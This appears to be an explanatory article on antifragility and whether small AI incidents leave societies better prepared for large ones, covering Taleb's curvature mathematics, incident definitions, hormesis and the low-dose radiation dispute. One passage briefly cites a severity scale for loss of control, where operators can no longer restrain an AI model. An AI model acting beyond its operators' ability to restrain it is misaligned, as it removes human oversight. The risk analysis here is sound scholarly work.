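# Antifragility, and whether societies can gain from AI incidents

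## What antifragility means and what is being claimed about AI

Antifragility is the property of a system that gains from shocks, variability and disorder. A fragile system is harmed by them, and a robust one is unchanged. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who became a professor of risk engineering at New York University, coined the word in 2011 and used it as the title of a book in 2012. Writers on medicine, engineering and machine learning have since adopted it. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), it underlies the hope that small AI failures, though painful, may leave societies better prepared for large ones.

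### The parcel and the word

*Antifragility* (Taleb, 2011) proposes the word "antifragile" for anything that benefits from variability on average. An antifragile thing can lose from a particular shock and still gain over the whole run of them. Taleb was answering the website Edge's 2011 question about which scientific concept would improve everybody's thinking. He gives the example of a box of glasses, which a sender marks "fragile" or "handle with care". The opposite would be a box marked "please mishandle", because rough treatment would improve its contents. Most people say the opposite of fragile is "robust", "solid" or "unbreakable", but a box of unbreakable things needs no label, since rough handling makes no difference to it. Taleb proposed a new word because he found no simple one for this in the main language families.

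Taleb sorts the world into three columns, which he calls the Triad, and illustrates each with a figure from Greek myth. Damocles, who dines under a sword hanging by a single hair, represents the fragile, because no jolt can improve his position and a small one may kill him. The Phoenix, which burns and rises again as it was, represents the robust. The Hydra, which grows two heads for each one cut off, represents the antifragile. Further down the table, Taleb lists centralised nation-states as fragile and decentralised city-states as antifragile. He says he found a general pattern of gain or loss behind every entry, but the essay contains no measurements for them, and the political rows are best read as conjectures.

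Taleb writes in *Antifragile: Things That Gain from Disorder*, "The resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better" (quoted in Farnam Street's *A Definition of Antifragile and its Implications*). His "resilient" here is close to his "robust", but engineers tend to separate the two. In *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), robustness means enduring a stress with neither harm nor gain, and resilience means adapting to it and ending up the same. Jin and Lee (2025), who call for an antifragile approach to AI safety in the conference paper *Position*, compare resilience to a rubber band that springs back to its old shape.

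Policy writers often use "resilience" more broadly than Taleb does. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, define it as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. If a country's hospitals suffer a cyberattack, repair their systems and end up harder to attack than before, the country is resilient in this sense. It is also antifragile in Taleb's sense if the improvement outweighs the damage. Some disputes about whether societies are antifragile or "only" resilient are disagreements about what "resilient" means.

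A system is antifragile only within limits. Taleb adds "up to a point" to his own examples, including evolution and the human body. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022), a paper on dosing cancer drugs, defines a system as antifragile with respect to one variable, over a specific range. For example, a body may gain from lifting weights but not from falling down stairs.

### Stressors, incidents and warning shots

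A stressor is an event or condition that strains a system, such as lifting a barbell. The dose is the stressor's size, such as fifty or a hundred pounds. Variability, or volatility, is how widely the doses spread around their average. Taleb illustrates it with a grandmother who is comfortable for two hours at 70 degrees Fahrenheit but might die if she spent an hour at 0 and then an hour at 140, even though the average temperature is the same. Her health is fragile to variations in temperature.

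The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Most incidents are undramatic. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public archive, added the case of an Australian patient who let an AI scribe transcribe her appointment with a urologist. The scribe inserted a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms, and the claim went into her medical record.

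A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either by luck or because a final safeguard worked. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), a research memorandum on the American armed forces, uses nearly the same definition but allows for slight consequences. Had the urologist spotted the false line and deleted it before anyone relied on it, the scribe's error would have been a near miss. The OECD classes potentially harmful events as "AI hazards", whereas the AI Incident Database collects "harms or near harms" together, so a count of AI incidents may include cases in which nobody was harmed. Whoever sets up a reporting scheme has to decide whether to include such cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a framework with seven dimensions, one of which is how far a risk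 has to materialise before it belongs in a report.

An ordinary example of a warning shot is a bad blood test that leads a person who feels well to change his diet. Writers on AI use the term in conflicting ways. The topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse) by making people worry about later catastrophes. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, defines it as an event that leaves a substantial fraction of governments and AI researchers much more worried. The essayist Gwern's definition is almost the opposite of the EA Forum's, since he describes a warning shot as an event in which nothing bad happened this time.

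A workable middle sense of "warning shot" is a limited AI incident or near miss that people take as evidence that a much larger harm is possible. An incident therefore becomes a warning shot only once somebody draws that lesson from it. Gwern complains that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because one observer sees a warning where another sees a minor bug that an engineer can patch.

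### Three claims under one name

People who invoke antifragility may be making any of three claims, and arguments slide easily from one to another.

The pebble claim is that many small harms do less damage than one large harm of the same total size. Taleb (2012), in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a draft chapter of the book, takes it from a rabbinical story. A king has sworn in anger to crush his son with a great stone, and an adviser saves both the son and the oath by having the stone broken up and thrown as pebbles. Similarly, one crash into a wall at fifty miles an hour damages a car far more than ten crashes at five. Taleb uses the story to identify what is *fragile*, and the pebbles do not make the son any stronger. He reasons that if small knocks hurt in proportion to their size, walking around the living room would kill a person within hours. Whatever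 has survived daily life must therefore be nearly immune to small shocks, and the danger to it comes from rare large ones.

The variability claim is that a system does better when stressors vary more around the same average. This is Taleb's original definition, and it rests on the mathematics of curved responses. In his illustration, two brothers each cover a mile in twenty minutes. One strolls the whole way, while the other idles for fourteen minutes and runs the distance in six. Taleb expects the runner to gain more in health and strength. In *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, a letter to *Nature* about a review of his book, Taleb insisted that the link between such curves and gaining from disorder is mathematical, not empirical. The mathematics does not establish which things in the world have such curves.

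The growth claim is that a system is stronger after a stress than it was before. The Hydra is an example of this, and the phrase "gets better" also refers to it.

A commute illustrates how the three claims differ. If a commuter allows ten spare minutes to catch her train, she can be delayed by three minutes on ten different mornings and still catch it every time. A single delay of thirty minutes makes her miss the train and lose an hour. The pebble claim is true of her, but she gains nothing from variability, and missing a train does not make her faster the next day.

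Her neighbour can walk to work in thirty minutes or take a bus, and a screen in his kitchen shows how long the bus will take. If the bus always takes thirty minutes, his commute is thirty minutes either way. If it takes twenty minutes on half the days and forty on the others, he rides on the good days and walks on the bad ones, and his average falls to twenty-five. If the bus times are ten and fifty minutes instead, his average falls to twenty. The variability claim holds for him, though he learns nothing and grows no stronger. The pebble claim fails, because he takes the same walk whether the bus is slightly late or very late. Financial options work the same way. The *Book Review* of *Antifragile* on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of paying $1 for the right to buy oil at $10 next year. The buyer can lose no more than the dollar and profits from a large rise, so he benefits from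 volatile prices, though the contract itself does not change.

A cyclist on the same street keeps meeting roadworks. Suppose that the time she loses on each detour and what she learns about the side streets are both proportional to the detour's length. Ten three-minute detours then delay her as much and teach her as much as one thirty-minute detour, so neither the pebble claim nor the variability claim is true of her. The growth claim is true of her, because after a month she knows the district and the next closure delays her less.

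For one kind of stressor over one range of doses, the pebble claim and the variability claim contradict each other. Ten delays of three minutes add up to the same total as one delay of thirty, but with less variability. The king's stone is therefore a reason to keep shocks small, not to welcome them. Variability and growth often occur together, especially in physical training. Taleb holds that one lift of a hundred pounds builds more strength than two lifts of fifty, up to the lifter's limit. Training is his favourite kind of example, which may be why claims about the two are so easy to confuse.

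### The claim about AI

The claim about AI is that small incidents leave institutions better able to prevent or absorb larger ones, and that this benefit outweighs the harm the small incidents do. The institutions are the companies that build AI, the hospitals and banks that buy it, and the regulators, courts and legislatures that govern it. Whether societies gain therefore depends on the amount of harm as well as on how much institutions improve.

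In an invented example, a country suffers ten small incidents that cost 1 million dollars each. It also faces a 5 per cent chance, over the following decade, of an AI accident that would cost 1 billion, which is an expected loss of 50 million. If the small incidents teach it enough to cut the chance to 3 per cent, it has lost 10 million and reduced its expected loss by 20 million. If they cut the chance only to 4.5 per cent, it has lost 10 million and reduced its expected loss by 5 million. In the second case the country has learned and is safer, but it would have been better off without the incidents. The benefit should also be measured against what the country would have learned had the incidents not happened, since it might have learned part of the lesson from research, drills or its neighbours' mistakes.

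Few people state the claim so fully. It usually appears as an expectation about politics. The essay *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives an example. Its author used to assume that some warning shot would come and that politicians would recognize the danger and legislate before it was too late, but is no longer sure.

Computer security offers a partial precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that worms spreading across the early internet did billions of dollars of damage, and that the defence came from rewards for reporting flaws, automated testing and better patching, without restrictions on access to computers. They do not claim that the better security was worth the damage. For a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading commercial websites, and they think it plausible that government action to improve security would have reduced the harm. They recommend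 investing in defences now, which makes sense even if society learns nothing from incidents.

Jin and Lee use Taleb's word directly, but apply it to AI systems. They want developers to expose models to rare and difficult events, in simulation or on a small scale, so that failures stay recoverable and each one widens the range of conditions the model can handle. They measure the danger as a "robustness gap", the difference in real-world value between the best available course of action and the one that looks best to someone whose distorted picture of the world gives rare disasters too little weight. They call such disasters inevitable in complex systems, but the theorem they rely on shows only that one can construct a distorted picture with a large gap wherever there are at least three possible states and two steps. Even if their programme succeeded, it would not establish the claim about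 institutions, because a regulator may learn nothing from failures that a company uses to retrain its model, or may learn from failures that the company never fixes.

### What must be true for it to hold

- The incidents have to produce a gain. Somebody must change a design, a rule or a habit because of them, and the change must lower later harm by more than the incidents cost. A return to normal is not enough. Near misses are attractive on this count because they cost little. CNA names one route from event to improvement, which is to change training so that it deals with the precursors of near misses.

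- The worst case has to have a limit. Taleb and West build this into the concept with the maxim "to do well one must first survive", and the formal definition in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012) requires robustness on the losing side as well as a gain on the other. If one of the "small" incidents can turn into ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, no later lesson can repay it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, draws a similar line for loss of control, in which operators can no longer restrain an AI model. As the report's co-author Ritika Verma explains in IST's *Q&A* (2026), the step from the third to the fourth of its five severity levels depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening.

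- The lessons have to carry over to larger events. A hospital that has dealt with the false entry about mushrooms may check its transcripts from then on. Whether anyone thereby becomes better at stopping an AI-assisted attack on a power grid depends on what the two failures have in common. Jin and Lee meet the same problem inside a model: further training on familiar data does not close the robustness gap while the rare disasters still count for almost nothing.

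- There has to be enough time. Institutions must turn the lesson into working safeguards before the larger event arrives, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the lag between the most advanced AI models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. The incident can itself use up the time. In *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the example is a severe pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI: governments would be busy with the sick, while the development of more powerful systems might continue at much the same speed.

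## How a curved response turns variability into gain or loss

The pebble claim and the variability claim both follow from Jensen's inequality, a fact about averages that the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. If the response to a stressor is a straight line, the average response depends only on the average dose, but if the response is curved, it also depends on how widely the doses vary. Varied doses give a higher average response than a steady dose equal to their average if the curve bends upwards (is convex), and a lower one if it bends downwards (is concave).

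*Performance in a variable world* illustrates this effect with an organism whose body is at 21°C for twelve hours each night and 31°C for twelve hours each day, an average of 26°C. Because the curve of its performance against temperature bends downwards, the organism performs worse on average than it would at a constant 26°C. Similarly, Taleb observes that traffic is much slower when 90,000 cars use a road in one hour and 110,000 in the next than when 100,000 use it in each, because every extra car adds more delay than the one before.

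### Measuring the curve around one dose

Taleb and West turn the inequality into a number that a doctor can compute for one average dose and one amount of variation:

F(x, λ) = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] / 2 − f(x)

Here x is the average dose, λ is how far the doses move above and below it, and f(x) is the response to a dose of x. The first part of the formula is the average response to one high dose and one low dose, and the last term is the response to a steady dose. If f measures a benefit, variation helps when F is positive, hurts when F is negative, and makes no difference when F is zero. Taleb and West call F "local fragility", which is confusing because F is positive when a benefit gains from variation.

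Suppose the benefit is the square of the dose, so f(x) = x². A steady dose of 10 gives a benefit of 100. Alternating doses of 5 and 15 supply the same total amount but give benefits of 25 and 225, which average 125, so F is 25. Taleb and West suggest replacing a steady dose with 120 per cent of it followed by 80 per cent, or, where the response favours unevenness, with 140 per cent followed by 60. On this curve, doses of 12 and 8 give an average benefit of 104 and doses of 14 and 6 give 116, so wider variation helps more.

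The steepness of the curve has no effect on F, because the slope's contributions at the high and low doses cancel out. A response that rises in a straight line therefore gains nothing from variation, however steep it is. For small λ, F is approximately λ²/2 times the second derivative of f, the rate at which the slope changes. The published paper puts a minus sign in front of this expression, which contradicts its own definition of F. Doubling λ roughly quadruples the effect.

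If f measures a harm, a positive F is a loss and a negative F is a gain. On the same curve, alternating doses of 5 and 15 do 125 units of harm on average and a steady 10 does 100, so the F of 25 is a loss. In Taleb and West's work on cancer, f is the size of the tumour after treatment, and they look for schedules with a negative F. If the tumour grows exponentially, uneven dosing leaves it smaller when the average of the growth rates at the high and low doses is below the growth rate at the steady dose. Research on breathing machines provides another example. According to Taleb and West's summary, continuous high pressure increases mortality, but occasional spikes can help reopen collapsed air sacs in the lungs.

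The sign of F can change along a single curve. Drug responses often follow an S-shaped curve called the Hill function, and Taleb and West plot one that rises from 0 to 100 and reaches 50 at a dose of 10. If the response is a benefit, a steady dose of 8 yields about 10, while alternating doses of 6 and 10 yield about 25 on average. A steady dose of 12 yields 86, but alternating 10 and 14 yields only 73. Variation stops helping at a dose of about 9.8, where the curve begins to bend downwards. Taleb and West argue that such changes are common, because a smooth response has to bend upwards as it leaves a floor and downwards as it approaches a ceiling. They therefore restrict antifragility to one variable and a specific range. A patient who gains from uneven doses of one drug at 8 may lose from them at 12, and neither result applies to another drug.

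### The losing tail

F compares averages, and a system can have a good average and still be heading for disaster. Taleb and Raphael Douady, of the French research organisation CNRS, deal with the bad outcomes directly in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*. They build their definition of fragility in five steps:

1. Arrange the possible outcomes from the worst on the left to the best on the right, and choose a central value, Ω.
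2. Choose a threshold, K, somewhere below Ω. For a coffee cup, K could be the point at which it breaks.
3. Measure how far outcomes spread on the losing side. The left semi-deviation, s⁻, is the average shortfall below Ω, with every outcome above Ω counted as zero. If p(x) is the probability density of outcome x, then s⁻ is the integral of (Ω − x)p(x) from minus infinity up to Ω.
4. Measure how much of that shortfall comes from outcomes below K. This quantity, ξ, is the same integral taken only up to K.
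5. Fragility at K is the rate at which ξ grows as s⁻ grows, or ∂ξ/∂s⁻.

Suppose that outcomes follow a bell curve and that the breaking point, K, lies two standard deviations below the centre. If the curve becomes 10 per cent wider, s⁻ grows by 10 per cent, but ξ grows by 56 per cent. About three quarters of the added shortfall comes from outcomes beyond K, although fewer than 4 per cent of outcomes lie there. A small error in estimating variability can therefore produce a large error in estimating the likelihood and severity of breakage. The result depends on K, and one object may be more fragile than another at a mild threshold but less fragile at a severe one.

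Few people know the full distribution of outcomes for a house or a bank, so Taleb and Douady look at how the outcome Y responds to an outside variable X, such as the strength of earthquakes. They write this response as Y = φ(X) and prove that Y is more fragile than X exactly when a weighted total of φ's second derivative over the losing side is negative. If K is far enough below the centre (about 1.6 standard deviations for a bell curve), the weights are positive in the tail and turn negative only near the centre, so a downward bend in the tail increases fragility. In the simplest case, φ bends downwards in the tail and is straight nearer the centre, and Y is then always more fragile than X. If each increase in shaking damages a house more than the last, more variable earthquakes add disproportionately to its worst outcomes.

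Taleb and Douady use the two tails to sort all responses into four types. A thick tail means that extreme outcomes are comparatively likely.

| Type | Losing tail | Gaining tail | Shape of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile (type 1) | Thick | Thick | Bends down on the losing side and up on the gaining side |
| Fragile (type 2) | Thick | Thin | Bends down |
| Robust (type 3) | Thin | Thin | Bends up on the losing side and down on the gaining side |
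| Antifragile (type 4) | Thin | Thick | Bends up |

A country could gain from unpredictable advances in AI, such as new drugs, and still face a real chance of catastrophe. Taleb and Douady would classify that country as fragile, however large its gains, so it would belong in the first row.

Establishing antifragility therefore takes at least two measurements, one to confirm that losses are capped and one to find the gain on the other side. Taleb and Douady give the example of a portfolio with 80 per cent of its money in safe assets, which can lose no more than 20 per cent of its value whatever happens to the rest. Another example is trial and error in which each error does limited harm. The cap has to hold in practice. They count an insured house as protected only on the assumption that the insurer is not itself a source of risk.

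Taleb and West count an expected gain only if there is no ruin. Even a small chance of ruin becomes more serious when the exposure repeats. There is a separate dispute about whether the concept has much content left after so many conditions.

### Finding fragility without probabilities

Since the danger shows up as a bend in the response, an analyst can look for the bend without knowing any probabilities. Taleb and Douady propose a test in which the analyst takes the model already in use, finds the inputs that matter, and moves one of them up and down by the same amount. She then divides the average of the two results by the original result. A ratio close to 1 means the response is nearly straight over that range, and a ratio well above or below 1 means it is curved.

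In their example, a government expects unemployment to average 9 per cent over three years and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8 per cent unemployment and 550 billion at 10 per cent. Those two figures average 312.5 billion, and the ratio of that average to the forecast is about 1.56. If unemployment is equally likely to be 8 or 10 per cent, the forecast is on average 112.5 billion too low, even though the government was right about average unemployment.

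The same method applies to banks. If a bank has tested itself against a 15 per cent fall in the stock market, Taleb and Douady would ask it to repeat the calculation at 10 and 20 per cent. If moving from 15 to 20 per cent increases the loss by more than moving from 15 to 10 reduces it, the bank is exposed to worse falls than the one it tested. They suggest trying 25 and 30 per cent as well. They cite Dexia, a bank that fell into financial distress a few days after passing a stress test.

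Taleb and Douady compare the test to measuring a child with a faulty ruler, which gives the wrong height but can still show that the child is growing. In his letter to *Nature*, Taleb argues that people can measure an object's fragility without its history or statistics, as long as they know whether harm accelerates as the stressor increases.

The test requires an estimate of the response at a higher dose, which an analyst can get only from a model or an experiment. Taleb and Douady also acknowledge that the test cannot detect a variable that the model leaves out. If a government's model ignores the cost of rescuing banks, the ratio will look reassuring even when the banks are the problem. The curve may also bend the other way at larger movements, so they recommend repeating the test with progressively larger ones.

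### The stone and the pebbles in numbers

The same calculation applies to harm in the story of the king's stone. Suppose that harm grows as the square of an incident's size. Ten incidents of size 1 (the pebbles) then do 10 units of harm in total, while one incident of size 10 (the stone) does 100. Over ten months, one pebble a month gives the same average dose as nine months of nothing and one month with the stone, but the stone does ten times the harm.

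The pebbles still do ten units of harm, so small incidents are better only when they replace a large one. If the pebbles arrive as well as the stone, the total is 110. The small incidents would then have to reduce the chance of the large one by at least ten percentage points to offset their own harm. The growth claim is that they would, and it needs separate evidence because the curve gives no reason to expect it.

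Breaking up a large event also helps only if the pieces are small enough. Splitting the king's stone into ten would not save his son if each piece were still heavy enough to kill him. Taleb and Douady apply their rule below the level at which the object breaks, and Taleb and West point out that harm levels off once something is totally broken.

Several small shocks also have to happen at different times to do less harm than one large shock. Taleb's example is the French bank Société Générale, which discovered the hidden positions of a rogue trader, Jérôme Kerviel, in January 2008. It rushed to sell nearly $70 billion of stocks and lost close to $6 billion in the sale. Taleb estimates that ten smaller banks, each with a rogue trader hiding a position a tenth the size, would have lost almost nothing in total, provided that the traders acted independently and at random times. If all ten banks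 had sold on the same day, the market would have had to absorb the same $70 billion of stocks. AI incidents may not meet this condition. If a thousand hospitals use the same transcription model, one faulty update could put errors into all their records in the same week.

The harm from AI incidents may not accelerate with their size. Taleb's argument from survival is persuasive for houses, because the earth has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day and houses still stand. Institutions have had far less time with modern AI, so their survival is weaker evidence that small incidents are harmless. Some small harms may accumulate. A thousand false entries scattered through medical records over several years could do more damage than a thousand in one day, because a hospital would be more likely to notice the sudden batch and correct it.

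### Why nobody can yet draw the curve for a society

To draw such a curve for a society facing AI incidents, researchers would need a measure of dose, a measure of response and a fixed period over which to compare them. They would also need responses to at least three doses, one average, one smaller and one larger. Taleb and West allow any measurable quantity as the dose, such as blood pressure or a shortage of calories. They insist that the response be equally precise, and suggest median life expectancy or a numerical index of health. They write that "such an analysis cannot apply" if nobody can express the response as a number.

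Even the dose is hard to measure. A false line in one patient's record and a cyberattack on a hospital may each count as one incident in a database, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of their size. Researchers could instead use money lost, people affected or hours of downtime, but these measures would rank the same incidents differently, and unreported incidents would still have no recorded dose.

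Measuring a different response can change whether a system counts as fragile or antifragile. In *Antifragility as a complex system's response to perturbations, volatility, and time*, Axenie, López-Corona and colleagues (2023) review uses of the idea in fields such as traffic control, robotics and cancer treatment. They conclude that one has to define a system's environment and objectives before asking whether it is antifragile, and that the answer can differ with the metric.

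Suppose many hospitals use an AI service that fails once a month. A one-hour failure delays no operations, a five-hour failure delays 10 and a nine-hour failure delays 80. These failures lead 0, 5 and 60 hospitals, respectively, to write a backup plan. If every failure lasts five hours, the result is 10 delayed operations and 5 backup plans a month. If the failures alternate between one hour and nine, the monthly averages rise to 40 delayed operations and 30 backup plans. The hospitals therefore lose from variability in delayed operations but gain from it in backup plans. To judge whether they gain overall, somebody has to decide how many delayed operations a backup plan is worth, which depends on what the plan will prevent in later years.

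Learning also changes the curve, but the formula for F uses the same f for the high, low and steady doses. A hospital that has written a backup plan responds differently to the next failure, so researchers would have to estimate separate curves for before and after the plan. They could instead define the response as all the losses over the following ten years, including those that the lesson prevents. They would then need to know what the losses would have been without the incident, while the AI systems were also changing.

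An oncologist can choose doses and compare patients on steady and uneven schedules, but a government cannot arrange for half of its otherwise identical societies to have steady AI incidents and the other half to have uneven ones. Comparing countries is of limited help because many use the same AI models and hear about one another's failures.

A society is also a mixture of institutions with different curves. Taleb and West consider a tumour made of drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells. If the two groups do not interact, F for the whole tumour is the weighted average of F for each group, and its sign can switch several times as the dose rises. Hospitals, banks and power companies do interact, so a researcher could not safely average their curves even if she had them. In applying antifragility to the nervous system, *Antifragile control systems in neuronal processing* also acknowledges that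 a system's payoff function may be unknown or impossible to measure.

The largest doses are the most important part of the curve and the least observed. A long record of mild AI incidents cannot establish that extreme losses are very unlikely, because the record would look much the same whether the response stayed mild at higher doses or became sharply worse just beyond the largest incident so far.

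Fragility to one kind of failure is easier to investigate. A hospital can estimate how many operations it would delay if its AI service failed for four, eight or twelve hours. If the average of the four-hour and twelve-hour figures is well above the eight-hour figure, the hospital loses from variability in the length of failures. It can act on that without knowing how likely a long failure is. However, it cannot determine from these estimates whether a failure would leave it stronger.

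## Hormesis: when a small dose strengthens

Biology has the best-documented cases of systems that stress makes stronger. Poisons, hunger and hard exercise harm an organism in large amounts, but in small amounts they can improve its health or growth. Biologists call this pattern hormesis. It is the nearest thing to scientific support for the growth claim, so the conditions under which it occurs suggest what an institution would need in order to gain from AI incidents.

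### From damage to overcompensation

In the late 1880s the German scientist Hugo Schulz exposed yeast to nearly a dozen disinfectants and found that low concentrations stimulated its metabolism. Such a response is called "biphasic" because low and high doses have opposite effects. *Hormesis* (2018), by the toxicologist Edward Calabrese, attributes Schulz's result to overcompensation, meaning that the yeast repaired slightly more than the disinfectant had damaged.

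When a stress damages a cell or disturbs its normal chemistry, it triggers signals that switch on repair, such as enzymes that mend DNA and a recycling process that clears away damaged parts. The repair does more than undo the damage, so for a while the cell performs better or withstands more than it did before. It then returns to its baseline. At high doses, the damage exceeds what the cell can repair. Some substances stimulate the cell directly, without the initial damage or disturbance.

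The heart is a well-studied case. In 1986 researchers showed that briefly interrupting the heart's blood supply reduced the damage from a later heart attack. Calabrese and Mattson (2017), in *How does hormesis impact biology, toxicology, and medicine?*, classify this "preconditioning" as hormesis because the protection rises and falls with the size of the first dose, as in other cases of hormesis. One critic objected that the response takes too long to help against a sudden threat. Calabrese and Mattson reply that preconditioning protects about an hour after the first stress and again between 12 and 72 hours after it.

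The benefit is modest. Calabrese's earlier review of the same name (2014) drew on more than ten thousand hormetic dose responses, most of which peaked at only 30 to 60 per cent above untreated controls. If untreated seedlings grow to 10 centimetres, the best dose would typically produce seedlings of 13 to 16. Calabrese and Mattson explain this ceiling by the limited resources that the response uses up. Organisms therefore differ from Taleb's Hydra, which can keep adding heads for as long as someone cuts them off.

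An effect of this size is easy to confuse with chance. According to Calabrese, experiments that test one dose below the threshold of harm find a peak effect of about 20 per cent, while those that test six or seven find about 60 per cent. He infers that experiments with few doses miss the best one, which usually lies 10 to 20 times below the threshold. Luck may explain part of the difference. If a substance did nothing and each group's result varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the best of seven groups would beat the control by about 14 per cent on average. Nearly 40 per cent of published dose responses are estimated to show hormesis under criteria fixed in advance. Calabrese and Mattson argue that poor study designs hide further cases.

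Toxicologists use "hormesis" for any stimulation at low doses, even when the effect is unwanted. Calabrese reports that low doses of many anti-tumour drugs stimulate human tumour cells in the laboratory. Similarly, a series of small cyberattacks could give the attackers as much useful practice as it gives the hospitals they attack.

Another possibility, raised by Taleb (2018) in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*, is that hormesis only restores an organism to normal. If human bodies are adapted to occasional hunger, a fast may just undo the effects of eating constantly. Calabrese cites experiments that fit this idea, in which organisms shielded from natural background radiation became less healthy and recovered when the radiation returned. An agency that has never handled an emergency may likewise improve after its first one, but only to the level of an agency that holds regular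 drills.

### The dispute over low-dose radiation

Radiation regulators rely on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that any dose raises cancer risk in proportion to its size. Critics propose either a threshold model, in which doses below some level do no harm, or a hormetic model, in which those doses do some good. Much of the evidence against LNT supports the threshold model at least as well as the hormetic one.

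Calabrese traces LNT to fruit fly experiments in the 1920s, which led geneticists to conclude that radiation damage to genes was irreversible and cumulative. The geneticists had irradiated mature sperm cells, which cannot repair their DNA. William Russell, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later studied more than two million mice and found that the damage depended on how fast the radiation arrived. Female mice that received about 27,000 times the background level showed no more mutations than unexposed mice. This suggests that their cells repaired the damage, but it does not show that the radiation benefited them. More direct evidence for hormesis comes from experiments in which very low doses switched on DNA repair and left less genetic damage than in unexposed controls.

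Most of the human evidence suggests only that low doses of radiation do no detectable harm. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) summarises an Idaho National Laboratory review, which found that studies had generally not shown significant harm from doses below 10,000 millirems delivered slowly. An abdominal and pelvic CT scan gives about 770 millirems. Devanney's *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient*, a polemic against the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, quotes analyses of atomic-bomb survivors in which cancer risk curved upwards with dose. If that is right, extrapolating in a straight line from high doses overstates the risk at low ones. Low doses would still carry some risk, however, and the curve shows no sign of a benefit.

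Supporters of LNT point to INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States that found more cancer deaths at higher accumulated doses. Devanney calls this use of the study circular. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* describes LNT as internationally accepted and backed by data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reconsidered the model on President Trump's orders and kept it. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the commission concluded that current evidence does not support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe.

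For statistical reasons, studies of people may be unable to settle the matter. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the radiation researcher David Brenner explains that scientists are looking for a very small increase on top of a very large background, since about 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer anyway. If a low dose raised that share to 40.1 per cent, a study would need nearly 4 million exposed people and as many unexposed ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. A fall to 39.9 per cent would be just as hard to detect, so the claim that low doses protect people has the same problem. The problem is worse for AI incidents, because if minor failures made a rare disaster slightly less likely, counting disasters would not reveal it for a very long time.

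Calabrese suggests that regulators compromise by setting the limit at the dose where the linear no-threshold (LNT) model predicts one extra cancer per 10,000 people. That dose is close to the one at which the hormetic model predicts the greatest benefit, so the limit would secure that benefit if hormesis were real and do very little harm if it were not.

The NRC has instead proposed abolishing the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already within the legal limits. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the rule gives companies a reason to maintain protective practices. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, thinks it has pushed them into ever stricter measures because people disagree about what is reasonable. Lyman and Caffrey disagree about the cost of avoiding small harms, and neither argues that the exposure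 would make workers healthier.

### Gaining from the dose while losing from variability

Even when a small dose helps, uneven doses may not. In a simple model of hormesis, the benefit of a dose x is f(x) = 4x − x². The benefit is 0 at a dose of 0, rises to 4 at a dose of 2 and falls back to 0 at a dose of 4. Larger doses do harm, with a benefit of −5 at a dose of 5.

A steady dose of 2 yields 4 every time. Alternating between 0 and 4 supplies the same total but yields 0 on average, so Taleb and West's F is −4. A milder alternation between 1 and 3 yields 3, so F is −1. Although the system gains from small stressors, its curve bends downwards everywhere, so uneven doses yield less than steady ones at any average dose.

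Conversely, a system can do better with uneven doses than with steady ones even though every dose harms it. Suppose the harm equals the square root of the dose, because there is less left to break as the dose grows. A steady dose of 4 then does 2 units of harm each time, while alternating between 0 and 8 does about 1.4 on average. The system would still be best off with no doses at all.

Taleb finds that one published hormesis curve starts with the same S-shape as many drug responses, so varying the dose would help at the lowest levels. But any smooth curve must bend downwards around its peak, so someone who has found the best dose does worse by varying it.

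Rest days don't necessarily contradict this. Lifters do better when they alternate training with rest, but whether their training counts as uneven depends on the period measured. The daily dose varies, but the weekly dose is steady if they follow the same programme every week.

A country could learn a lot from minor AI failures that occur at a steady rate and still suffer badly if the same number came in bursts. Evidence that it learns from small incidents therefore would not establish that it gains from unpredictable ones.

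### Evidence from people

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010), Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Silver followed a national American sample over several years and compared people by how much adversity they had experienced in their lifetimes. People with some adversity reported less distress and more satisfaction with life than people with either none or a great deal, and recent misfortunes affected them least. Hormesis would predict this pattern. However, the study was observational, and people who report no adversity may be unusual in other ways, such as having few close relationships to lose.

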